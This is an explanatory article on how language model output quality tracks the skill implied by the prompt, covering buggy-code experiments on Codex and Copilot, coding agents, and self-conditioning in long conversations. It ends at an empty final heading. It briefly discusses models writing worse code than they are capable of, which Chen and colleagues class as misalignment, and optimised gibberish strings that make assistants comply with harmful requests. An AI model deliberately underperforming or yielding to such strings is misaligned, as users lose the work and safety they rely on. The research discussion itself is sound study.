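# How language model output quality tracks the competence implied by the prompt

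## How a prompt can imply a skilled or an unskilled author

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in the text so far, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next (a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). To write a passage, a program repeatedly draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the network again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude produce their answers this way.

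Developers build these models in two stages. They first produce a base model by training a network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of existing text, such as books, forum threads, news and source code. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training on instructions, human preferences or tasks with checkable answers. The first stage rewards the network only for giving a high probability to whatever a person wrote next, good or bad.

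People write with very different levels of skill. The person answering a programming question on a forum may maintain the compiler or be in the second week of a course, and a network that predicts both people's replies well has to predict different things for each. So the quality of a model's output may depend on the implied competence of its context, meaning how skilled the author of the continuation would be, judging from the text so far. The same model might produce better work, with fewer errors, when the prompt reads like an expert's than when it is full of errors.

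### Why a good predictor estimates who is writing

An author's skill is a latent variable, a quantity that the text does not state but that a predictor can infer and use. There are many others. Continuing a forum discussion takes some model of the participants' goals, writing styles and temperaments, as Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*. For skill alone, the prediction looks like this:

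P(x | c) = Σₛ P(x | s, c) × P(s | c)

Here c is the context, x a possible continuation and s a level of author skill. The probability of x given c is a sum over skill levels, where each term is the probability that an author at that level would continue with x, multiplied by the probability that the author is at that level given c. The second factor comes from Bayes' rule, by which a skill level gains weight in proportion to how likely an author at that level was to write the context. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write the same equation as an integral over a broader hidden state that includes the author's emotions, beliefs and goals.

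This sum describes the text that people produce. Developers don't write it into the network, but training pulls the network toward it. For each token, training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Kang and colleagues point out that minimising this penalty is equivalent to minimising the divergence between the network's predictions and the distribution of the training text. If the text were representative and training ran to convergence, the two would match. Real networks don't fully reach that match, and a network could also approximate the sum without having an identifiable part that represents s.

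### Two kinds of programmer

Suppose half of all programmers are weak and put bugs in 60% of the functions they write, while the other half are strong and put bugs in 10%. Without context, the best prediction is that a function has a 35% chance of containing a bug, the average of the two rates.

Suppose the context contains three functions by one author, all with bugs. A weak author writes three buggy functions with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and a strong author does so with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The odds are 216 to 1 that the author is weak, and the predicted bug rate for the fourth function is just under 60%. If all three functions are correct, the probabilities are 0.064 for a weak author and 0.729 for a strong one, so the chance that the author is weak is about 8% and the predicted bug rate is 14%.

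| Functions read | Chance of a weak author, all buggy | Next bug rate, all buggy | Chance of a weak author, all correct | Next bug rate, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 35% | 50% | 35% |
| 1 | 86% | 53% | 31% | 25% |
| 2 | 97% | 59% | 16% | 18% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 60% | 8% | 14% |

The prediction changes most over the first few functions, and a bug is stronger evidence than a correct function. One bug multiplies the odds of a weak author by six, while one correct function divides them by only 2.25, because weak programmers also get many functions right. More than two correct functions are therefore needed to offset one bug. A context with one bug and three correct functions gives a predicted bug rate of 27%, about double what the three correct functions would give alone. In this example, there is a limit to how much a prompt can help, because no amount of correct code lowers the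 prediction below 10%, the strong programmers' bug rate.

Inferring the kind of author also improves prediction. A predictor that always gives a 35% chance of a bug has an average loss of about 0.93 bits per function, while one that could tell the two kinds of author apart would have a loss of 0.72 bits. Training therefore favours this inference wherever the context offers a clue.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats prompting as conditioning on an observation, from which the model infers the states of the world most likely to have produced it. On this account, a prompt can say that its author is an expert, but it can't condition the model on that being true. Similarly, putting the words "New York Times" in a prompt is different from conditioning on the article having run on the newspaper's website. In the two-programmer world, the effect of a header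 reading "expert code" depends on how often each kind of programmer uses it. If strong programmers use it twice as often as weak ones, the predicted bug rate drops from 35% to 27%. If both kinds use it equally often, the rate doesn't change.

### Models as simulators of authors

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) stated this idea in general form. He claimed that language models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, which then shape what they write. To demonstrate this on a small scale, he made up an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believed a certain set of propositions, another believed a different set, and the third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 short articles without author labels. Five tokens into an unseen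 article, a linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, it generated that type's propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas's toy authors differ in belief but not in skill, and real authors are harder to divide into clear groups. He states that the evidence from real models covers only narrow aspects of an author's state.

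The essay *Simulators*, published the same year under the name janus, supplied the vocabulary. It calls the trained model a simulator, comparable to a law of physics, and calls the characters and authors that appear when someone runs it simulacra. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) compare the model to a player in a game of 20 questions rather than to an actor who has studied one part. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object keeps its answers consistent with its earlier ones without settling on an object. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. A role is similarly a spread of possible characters that each new line narrows. The first rows of the table show this narrowing, since after one bug the author is probably weak but may still be strong. Shanahan and colleagues take no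 position on whether anything inside the network explicitly represents the characters.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a good predictor has to model an author's surroundings as well as the author, because what people write depends on both. Errors in a context therefore need not imply more errors. A buggy function may come from a weak programmer, but it may also open a lesson on debugging, in which case the next function is most likely the corrected version.

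The simulator view applies most directly to base models, and opinions differ on how post-training changes it. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, hold that an assistant is still a simulated character, selected and refined by post-training, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Kang and colleagues think post-training damages the mixture more thoroughly. They argue that because developers want one consistent voice, the personality in the hidden state largely stops depending on the context. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of dialogue. The base models assigned human replies roughly the same likelihood as their own samples, while the post-trained versions assigned a much higher likelihood to their own output than to human text. This is evidence about voice and might not extend to skill, since an assistant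 could keep an even tone and still write worse code after bad code.

### Capability and performance

The ideal predictor in the example produces buggy code 60% of the time after three buggy functions and 14% of the time after three clean ones, though its knowledge of programming is the same in both cases. We therefore distinguish capability, which is the best that anyone can get a model to do on a task, from performance, which is what the model does under a particular prompt.

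The same bad answer can come from an author who does not know better or from one who writes it deliberately. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story character who states that water boils at 50°C. The story's author may have known better and wanted the character to be wrong, or may have believed it. Marks and colleagues add a third possibility, that the digits serve some unrelated purpose, such as a coded message. If a language model is the author, the first case is performance below its capability and the second is a limit of its capability.

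In *Simulators*, janus argues that even better models can imitate unskilled authors. Under the essay's prediction orthogonality thesis, a predictor can simulate agents with any aims and any degree of competence, "bounded above but not below by the model's power". For example, a perfect predictor of programmers who write bugs in 60% of their functions would write bugs just as often. The essay argues that training aims at realism, which includes faithfully predicting people who are likely to be wrong. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells an anecdote from the essay in which a user got a dumb answer from a GPT model, asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question, and got a smart one. The anecdote illustrates the kind of gap to look for, but it is weak evidence because it involves one user and one question, and repeating the original prompt might have worked as well.

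It also shows why capability is difficult to measure. As janus notes, no benchmark is sure to reach a model's upper limit, because some untried prompt may do better, so any measured score is a lower bound. Researchers can run one model under several prompts, take the best score as a floor for its capability, and count how far the other scores fall below it as lost performance. The experiment with buggy prompts on OpenAI's code model Codex works this way.

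### Four other explanations

If a researcher prompts a model with buggy functions and the next function it writes has more bugs than usual, the mixture-over-authors account predicts that result, but so do at least four other accounts. An experiment supports the mixture account only to the extent that it rules out the others.

The model may be copying errors from the prompt. Shanahan and colleagues describe how a model given a few examples of a pattern will often "carry on in the same vein". Hubinger and colleagues add that even someone who regards a language model as a loose collection of heuristics has to allow for induction heads, which are components that match a pattern to an earlier occurrence and repeat what followed it. If every function in the prompt runs its loop one step too far, a model can reproduce that error without estimating anyone's skill. In the formula, this effect enters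 through the first factor, where the context acts directly on the continuation. Researchers can rule it out by counting errors of a kind that the prompt does not contain, preferably on a different sort of task. The distinction blurs when a model copies the general standard of the work rather than a particular error, because the author account predicts the same behavior.

A prompt full of errors may also lower output quality just because it is unusual. Few real files have a subtle bug planted in every function, and a network can perform badly on text unlike anything in its training. Marks and colleagues discuss an extreme case, near-gibberish strings that other researchers found by optimisation and that make assistants comply with harmful requests. They doubt that these strings work by implying a more compliant character, and compare the effect to a software bug. Such disruption should mostly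 lower quality, so a context that raises quality above the default is evidence against this explanation. Comparing the prompt with one that is equally odd but free of errors also helps to test it.

Persona prompts raise a different problem because they are also instructions. An assistant told to "answer as a ten-year-old would" may write badly because its developers trained it to follow instructions. Kang and colleagues note that post-trained models are more sensitive to wording that resembles an instruction, even an implicit one. Using base models avoids most of this problem, as does using cues that request nothing, such as a history of wrong answers. A stricter test shows the model poor work but asks for correct work, so that the instruction conflicts with the competence the prompt implies.

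The fourth possibility is that the prompt changes the style of the output but not its correctness. Human and automated judges may reward expert vocabulary and a confident tone even when the answer is no more correct. Testing this requires a measure that ignores style, such as whether a program passes its tests or how strong a chess move is.

An early experiment that Andreas recounts shows how hard it is to separate these accounts in practice. Lin and colleagues wrote questions whose most common answer on the internet is false. With a default prompt, about 38% of the models' answers were truthful. A prompt that credited the answers to a "Professor Smith", after careful deliberation, raised the figure to 58%, and one containing conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to below 20%. The sample questions in the prompts were unrelated to the test questions, so the models could not have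 copied specific answers. Disruption would not explain a rise, and the answers were scored for truth, regardless of style. But the helpful prompt also stated outright that the author wanted to answer truthfully, so the models may have been following that as an instruction, and the prompt changed the author's aim at least as much as the author's skill.

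## Code models after buggy code

Programming is a good subject for testing implied competence, because a program passes or fails its tests regardless of its style. OpenAI ran an early experiment of this kind on Codex, a family of GPT models that it had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. This further training was only next-token prediction, so Codex was a base model for code. A related version powered Copilot, GitHub's autocomplete tool.

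In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used 158 problems from HumanEval, their collection of short programming exercises. Each problem gives the model a Python function's name and arguments and a description of what the function should do, and the model writes the body. Automatic tests check whether the finished function returns the right answers.

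The researchers took 30 of these problems and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for each one. Before every problem in the test, they placed three solved problems, either all correct or all buggy. They drew the three at random from the 30, excluding the problem being tested. They also ran the test without any solved problems, and with a comment telling the model to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". They tested models of several sizes at a temperature of 0.2, a setting that keeps the output close to the model's most probable tokens.

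The bugs resemble mistakes real programmers make. One function is meant to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but because of a one-letter typo it sorts the whole sentence again for every word. Another is meant to list the planets between two given planets, but it returns an empty result if the first planet is farther from the sun than the second. In a sample prompt, these functions come before a problem about turning a list of numbers into a palindrome, where neither bug could recur in the same form.

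Codex solved fewer problems after buggy examples than after correct ones. Instructing it to write correct code helped a little, but a gap remained, and it was wider in larger models. Codex also did better with correct examples than with none. Part of that improvement may be unrelated to skill, since three worked examples also show the model what sort of answer the test requires.

The experiment holds up well against several rival explanations. Codex could not fail a problem just by repeating a line from the prompt. It may have repeated a type of mistake, but pass rates don't show whether it did. None of the buggy prompts requested bad code, and one version explicitly requested good code. The remaining rival explanation is that buggy prompts worsen the model's output because they are unusual input.

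### Misalignment or unusual input

Chen and colleagues classed the result as misalignment. They informally call a model misaligned if it is "capable" of a task that people want it to do but "chooses" not to do it, whereas a model that lacks the ability is merely incompetent. They acknowledge that it is unclear to what extent such a model has intentions, and say that Codex is better described as trying to continue the prompt than as trying to help.

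For experiments they offer a more exact version. Suppose a model outputs B where the user would prefer A. The model is misaligned if it meets two conditions:

- It is capable of outputting A instead.
- It is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model counts as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by changing the prompt, fine-tuning it on far less data than its original training used, or altering its internals, as long as the method draws out an ability the model already had. It also counts as capable if it succeeds at another task that requires the first.

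Chen and colleagues argue that Codex meets the first condition because it wrote fewer bugs after correct examples. For the second, they assume that fine-tuning could easily teach the model to detect the instruction to write correct code, but they did not test this. They say in a footnote that the definition has various problems. The definition also covers models that do exactly what training rewards. The ideal predictor of the two kinds of programmer would count as misaligned if it could also tell which kind of code the user wanted.

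The objection about unusual input applies to the first condition. Codex writes good code after good examples, but this shows only that it can do so in that context. If buggy examples disrupt it because they are unusual, the result is a failure of robustness instead. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they designed the bugs to be common ones that usually let a program run but return a wrong answer.

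This reply is plausible but incomplete. Single bugs of this kind are common, but three in a row, each contradicting a clear description, are probably much rarer. The experiment had no control prompt that was equally odd but free of errors, such as correct functions with descriptions in a strange format. The instruction result gives some indirect support to Chen and colleagues' view. Adding the instruction recovered part of the loss with the buggy code still in the prompt, so the model was still able to perform at least that much better.

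### Why the gap may grow with size

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that larger models still wrote more correct code after buggy examples than smaller models did, but fell further below their own performance after correct examples. The paper attributes this larger drop to imitation, since a model that predicts the data better will also be better at continuing buggy code with more bugs. A larger model would be better at recognising which of the two kinds of programmer wrote the code it is given.

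The gap between scores with and without buggy examples could also grow simply because larger models solve more problems to begin with. With one attempt at each HumanEval problem and no solved examples, the 300-million-parameter version of Codex solved 13.2% and the 12-billion-parameter version solved 28.8%. If buggy examples made every model lose a quarter of its successes, the smaller model would lose 3.3 percentage points and the larger one 7.2. The gap would more than double even though both models responded to the bugs equally strongly. To show that larger models are more sensitive to bugs, researchers would need to find that these models lose a larger share of their successes.

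Chen and colleagues inferred from the trend that the problem would probably persist, and might get worse, with more data, more parameters and longer training. They were extrapolating from one family of models trained only to continue code, before post-training became standard for coding assistants.

### A bug inside the function being completed

Later experiments often put the bug in the function that the model has to finish. This is closer to how people use autocomplete, but it is a worse test of inferred competence. A bug inside the function makes the task harder even for a skilled programmer, so a drop in quality may not come from the skill that the context implies. Bugs in unrelated functions avoid this problem because they leave the task unchanged.

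Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, built buggy-HumanEval, a set of 1,896 unfinished programs, each containing a potential bug. They took correct solutions, replaced one operator with its opposite, such as a plus with a minus, and kept only changes that made the program fail a test. They then cut the solution off somewhere after the change and had a model write the rest. For example, one function tracks a bank balance and should report whether it ever drops below zero. If the given code subtracts each deposit instead of adding it, the obvious next line, which checks for a negative balance, gives the wrong answer.

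The table shows the percentage of single attempts that passed all tests, for two sizes each of the code models CodeGen and InCoder. The middle column shows results when the prompt contained only the problem description and the function's header.

| Model | Correct beginning | No code written yet | Beginning with one bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 43.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
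| CodeGen, 2 billion | 54.9% | 9.3% | 3.1% |
| InCoder, 1 billion | 41.1% | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| InCoder, 6 billion | 50.6% | 6.9% | 1.0% |

One wrong operator therefore did more harm than deleting the partial solution. Real mistakes had a similar effect in a second set, which Dinh and colleagues made from rejected and corrected programming contest submissions. Pass rates there fell from 24.1–37.8% after a correct beginning to 1.2–4.3% after a buggy one.

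Although these drops look dramatic, they reveal little about whether the models inferred a weak author. When Dinh and colleagues inspected failures of the larger CodeGen model, they found that in 90% of the cases its common completions had stayed the same despite the bug. The model continued as though the operator were correct, so the program failed. A model that had taken the bug as a sign of poor skill should have changed what it wrote and added errors of its own. Dinh and colleagues call this insensitivity, whereas researchers usually worry that models are too sensitive to small changes in the input.

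Repairing the existing code recovered some of the loss. Dinh and colleagues looked for the line whose tokens were least probable relative to the model's preferred tokens, and had InCoder rewrite it before completion. The larger CodeGen model's pass rate on buggy-HumanEval rose from 3.1% to 24.9%. So token probabilities carried some information about where the bug was, even though ordinary completion made little use of it. The same procedure lowered the pass rate after correct beginnings from 54.9% to 49.6%, because it sometimes rewrote correct code.

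A skilled programmer can sometimes complete a buggy function correctly by writing unusual code around the bug, and the models occasionally did too. In one case they continued correctly after a reversed comparison by taking a different route through the loop. But even for an expert, working around a bug that can't be edited is harder than finishing a correct function, so the low pass rates reflect this added difficulty as well as any effect of implied skill.

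### Models that repeat historical bugs

A model can also write a known bug when the prompt doesn't contain it. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in open-source Java projects and their fixes. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line, had them continue it, and compared the first line each model wrote with the bug and its fix.

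On average, each model produced about 151 lines that matched or resembled the fix and 149 that matched or resembled the bug. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly in 12.3% of these cases, compared with 29.9% for ordinary lines of similar structure. These figures measure text similarity, not pass rates, because a single line can't be run on its own. A line that differs from both versions might still work.

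Guo and colleagues report that, on average, 44% of the models' errors were exact copies of the historical bugs, though pooling the counts in their table gives about 40%. The share was 83% for GPT-4o and 15% for Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. GPT-4o reproduced the historical bug word for word in 152 cases and the fix in 151, which suggests that it had memorised both versions of the projects' code.

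Inferred competence is a poor explanation for these results. The faulty line isn't in the context, so the model can't use it as evidence about the author. The ordinary lines used for comparison came mostly from the same files as the faulty ones, so the surrounding code should imply about the same skill for both. Memorization of the old code better explains the exact copies. Some lines may also be difficult for the model for the same reasons that the programmer got them wrong.

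Earlier work had found the same tendency in Codex. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues tested Codex and similar models on 16,899 one-line Java bugs and found that they reproduced the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix. Adding automatically generated comments to the preceding code reduced the rate of known bugs for most models. For Codex, even comments generated from the buggy code improved the ratio of fixes to bugs. Commented code might imply a more careful author, which would fit the competence account. But comments also change the text before the bug, and may just make a memorised passage harder to recall.

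More recent work links the errors to the models' training data. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) groups bugs by whether that data contained the buggy version, the fixed version, both or neither. The models generated bugs more often than fixes in every group, most strongly where the data contained only the bug. Yet the fixes generally scored better on measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to each version's tokens. A model can therefore write the bug even when such a measure favors the fix, which is another reason to judge quality by what models produce.

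### Author names and other cues around one vulnerability

Chen and colleagues predicted that Codex would continue insecure code with more insecure code, just as it continued buggy code with more bugs. Security researchers tested a version of this prediction on Copilot in 2021. They started with a short Python program containing an unfinished function that removes an email address from a database. They changed one feature of the program at a time, collected up to 25 usable suggestions for each version, and checked them for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query through an input field.

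| Change to the program | Vulnerable suggestions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 | 24% |
| Author given as Andrey Petrov, lead author of a very popular Python library | 4 of 25 | 16% |
| Author given as the study's own lead author | 11 of 24 | 46% |
| Tabs in place of spaces | 9 of 25 | 36% |
| Misspelled names and comments | 13 of 23 | 57% |
| Function's description reworded | 10 of 25 | 40% |
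| Function's description removed | 13 of 25 | 52% |
| Description begins "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 | 40% |
| Note saying that an SQL injection flaw was fixed | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| Secure database function added above | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| Vulnerable database function added above | 17 of 18 | 94% |

The researchers expected Petrov's name to help because many people have checked his code for security problems. The number of vulnerable suggestions fell, but only from six to four. The lead author's name raised it to eleven, and rewording the description, a change unrelated to anyone's skill, raised it to ten. With two names and one program, the test can't separate an effect of reputation from Copilot's general sensitivity to small changes. Copilot also wrote more vulnerable code with explicit references to security than without them.

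Misspellings, a natural sign of a careless author, had a larger effect on security, even though a misspelled word is a different kind of error from an unsafe query. But removing the description produced the same number of vulnerable suggestions, so the misspellings may have had this effect by making the task less clear.

The code next to the unfinished function made by far the biggest difference. Almost all of Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable when that code was a vulnerable database function, and none were when it was a secure one. This is strong evidence that Copilot followed the quality of nearby code, but weaker evidence that it estimated the author's competence. The nearby and unfinished functions both query a database, so Copilot could reuse the way the first one built its query. Chen and colleagues' examples solved different problems, so there was less to copy.

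### Coding agents in poorly written repositories

Unlike autocomplete, recent coding agents respond to an instruction by searching a repository (the full set of files in a software project), editing several files and running tests. The models behind them have also gone through post-training for such work. If these models still match the standard of the code around them, they should fail more often in badly written repositories.

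Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested this in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* using six pairs of repositories. The two versions in each pair behave the same, but one has far more violations of the rules in SonarQube, a program that checks code for poor practices. For three pairs, agents made a clean repository messier by duplicating logic, adding dead code and folding small functions into large ones. For the other three, agents cleaned up a messy repository. In one of the degraded projects, violations per thousand lines rose from 0.7 to 20.7.

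Trivedi and Schmitt then had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt each of 33 tasks ten times in each version, for a total of 660 trials. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean repositories and 92.1% in the messy ones. The direction of the difference varied between projects, favouring the clean version by 5.0 percentage points in one and the messy version by 6.5 in another. The agent did work more efficiently in the clean repositories, using about 7% fewer input tokens and returning to files it had already edited 34% less often.

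This result counts against the idea that a current agent writes less correct code because the code around it looks careless. It doesn't contradict the Codex result, because the messy repositories were built to work as well as the clean ones, so they implied an untidy programmer more than one who makes errors. With pass rates above 90%, the tasks may also have been too easy to reveal a small effect, and the tests did not measure whether the agent's own code was messier in messy repositories. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes the checker, but finding an effect on correctness would have advertised it better.

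Trivedi and Schmitt also describe a benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues in which agents extend their own code many times. The code tended to become wordier and less structured, and ended up 2.3 times as long as code that people maintained. Agents could be lowering their standards after reading their own poor work, but they could equally be writing wordy code whatever they read, with the excess building up over many rounds.

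Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects for *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* An agent attempted each later change twice, once in a repository containing the developers' earlier work and once in one containing its own. Across five coding systems with two models each, the share of tasks solved was 5.6 percentage points lower when agents built on their own work.

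Errors in the inherited code accounted for most of the drop in agents' success rate. Two-thirds of the repositories containing the agent's own changes already failed tests from earlier tasks, and agents starting from those repositories solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than agents starting from the developers' code. When the agent's earlier code passed all its tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did 2.7 points better than from the developers' code, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better.

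Faulty code lowered later performance, while working code by the same agent did not. Implied competence would produce this pattern, but so would having to build on broken parts. In one case from the study, an agent split a file into lines incorrectly, then reused that faulty logic in its next task and failed. The same agent solved the task when it started from the developers' version. The failure resembles completing a function that already has a bug in it.

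The benchmark could support a better test, because 55 of its 200 later changes are functionally independent of earlier behaviour, while the other 145 extend, modify or depend on it. If inherited errors also lowered success on the independent changes, reliance on broken code would be a less likely cause, and the result would be closer to what Chen and colleagues found with unrelated functions.

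## Mistakes earlier in a conversation

A chatbot's context contains its own earlier answers, some of which may be wrong. If the model infers an author's skill from the context, a mistake in one turn should make mistakes in later turns more likely, even on unrelated questions. This rise in a model's error rate after it reads its own errors is called self-conditioning. Much of the evidence concerns a narrower effect that is easily confused with it, in which a model repeats one particular wrong answer.

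### A running sum with planted errors

The term comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), whose paper *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses a task with steps so simple that most models almost always get each one right. The prompt lists 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total without showing any working. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and 57.

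If a model has the same accuracy p on every turn, its chance of getting through t turns without a mistake is pᵗ. This chance falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) turns, which is 69 turns at 99% accuracy. Sinha and colleagues first tried about seven open models. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, was nearly perfect on the first turn but dropped below one half within 15 turns.

Accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model changed the previous total by the right amount, so adding the right amount to a wrong total still counted as correct. The fall was therefore not simply one early error carrying through to every later total.

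The decline could come from the growing length of the context or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history was fully correct, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and length can't explain this further drop because the conversations were equally long.

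Larger models were more accurate in long conversations but no more resistant to earlier errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy also fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose.

The user names a new word each turn, so a model can't usually fail by repeating a total from the history. This makes the result better evidence for implied competence than a test that repeats the same question. Sinha and colleagues describe the change as a drift toward a personality that makes errors. But wrong totals also make the task less clear, because the model has to work out whether to add to the wrong total or correct it. They also serve as bad worked examples. A model that learned from them that totals need not add up would get worse without estimating anyone's skill.

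### Reasoning before the answer

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues turned on "thinking" in the Qwen3 models, which reinforcement learning had trained to write out reasoning before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many errors they planted in the earlier answers, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the model's tendency to produce text that resembles the context. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn more independently. The reasoning they inspected did not refer back to earlier answers.

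Merely asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have this effect, and they still got worse as planted errors increased. This version was harder to run cleanly because the models stopped reasoning unless the history contained earlier reasoning, and a wrong answer after correct reasoning would be a contradiction. Sinha and colleagues therefore used a program to generate flawed reasoning as well, and accuracy still fell.

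Telling the Gemma3 models to recheck the running total before each turn helped early on, but the checks soon filled their context. Showing a model only the most recent turns worked better. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the latest total, but it would fail on a task that depends on information from 50 turns earlier.

Reasoning may protect a model less when the earlier mistake is a failed attempt at a hard problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. Errors in the new reasoning tended to have a similar structure to the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model itself removed the effect. The results could differ from those for the running sum because a failed proof contains an argument the model can follow,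 while an old total does not.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in agents. They read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it, typically because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These percentages cover only failed runs, and an agent may repeat a bad search just because it can't produce a better one.

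An agent's errors also have effects outside the conversation, such as a broken file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the experiments behind self-conditioning had no environment outside the conversation, so they can't separate the record of an error from its effects. As the title indicates, deleting the record can do harm if the damage remains.

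### Long runs that fail for other reasons

A model can get worse over a long run even without mistakes to imitate. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code in capitals, add two numbers and repeat a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its context, and Serval scored several parts of each answer separately. The test was run with 20 different ledgers on each of two machines.

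The model's error rate differed between parts of the task. It made no mistakes in the count in 8,000 steps per machine, and on the first machine, errors in the code and the sum stayed below half a percent of steps. On that machine, the rate of first errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half to 1.1% in the second. Most of these late errors were failures to recognise a code from 150 or more records back, or false reports of duplicates. False reports rose from 1 in 3,860 new codes to 39 in 3,740. Codes from 5 or 40 records back were no harder to recognise late in the run.

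Serval then counted only steps with no earlier error of any scored kind. The duplicate error rate still rose, from 0.11% to 1.3% on one machine and from 0.08% to 1.2% on the other. This evidence is weak because only five late errors remained on each machine, but it suggests that at least part of the decline came from a harder memory task.

In a further test, Serval added 10 to the model's count once, around step 100. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. The wrong count persisted because the model built each number on the previous one, as the task instructed, which doesn't require inferring anything about the author's ability.

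The ledger also tests whether errors spread from one skill to another, though Serval did not design it for that purpose. When a block of irrelevant text came before every record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs on both machines. On one machine, 63% of all lines then had a wrong count. If those lines implied a careless author, errors in copying and addition should have increased too. The error rate for codes and sums was 0.58%, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. Given the uncertainty, the rate could have risen by up to about a fifth on that machine and about 60% on the other, so a modest effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. This is not a severe test, because a count that slips once and then rises correctly contains only one real mistake, however many lines it affects.

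### The same wrong answer again

People often ask a chatbot the same question again after it fails. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Pigeonholing*, their term for the way a bad context narrows a model's answers and leads it to repeat mistakes. They either inserted a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply, once or several times, or had the user suggest it ("I think the correct answer is ..."). They then asked the original question without hinting that the earlier answer was wrong.

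The table shows the accuracy of three commercial models on a spatial reasoning test of 43 geometry problems, with the drop from each model's normal score in brackets.

| Model | No planted answer | Model's wrong answer, shown twice | User's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% (−64%) | 17.9% (−61%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% (−6%) | 68.6% (−19%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% (−41%) | 41.3% (−36%) |

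Nam and colleagues report average losses of 37% and 39%, which are the means of the relative losses in each column. In percentage points, the average falls are about 20 and 22. The models differed widely: Claude lost little accuracy after its own supposed mistakes, while GPT-4.1 lost almost two-thirds. Reasoning protected Qwen3 in the running sum but did not protect Gemini here, which lost heavily even though it could use up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning.

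In coding, the average loss was 36% after five turns with a wrong solution and 45% after a wrong suggestion from the user. For each model, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems that the model had failed at its first attempt. The comparison within each model is fair because the model attempted the same 50 problems with and without the planted error. But these problems are near the limit of what the model can do, so starting scores tend to be low and losing a few successes is a large percentage drop. The loss may be different on problems that the model normally solves.

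Some errors would also occur in a conversation with no earlier mistakes. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice in the same chat. Asking them again in a new chat corrected none of them. A user who sees a repeated error therefore can't tell whether the conversation caused it without starting a new one.

Repeating a mistake lowered accuracy further. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their average accuracy after one planted mistake, and 24% to 62% after five copies of it.

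### Copying or inferred incompetence

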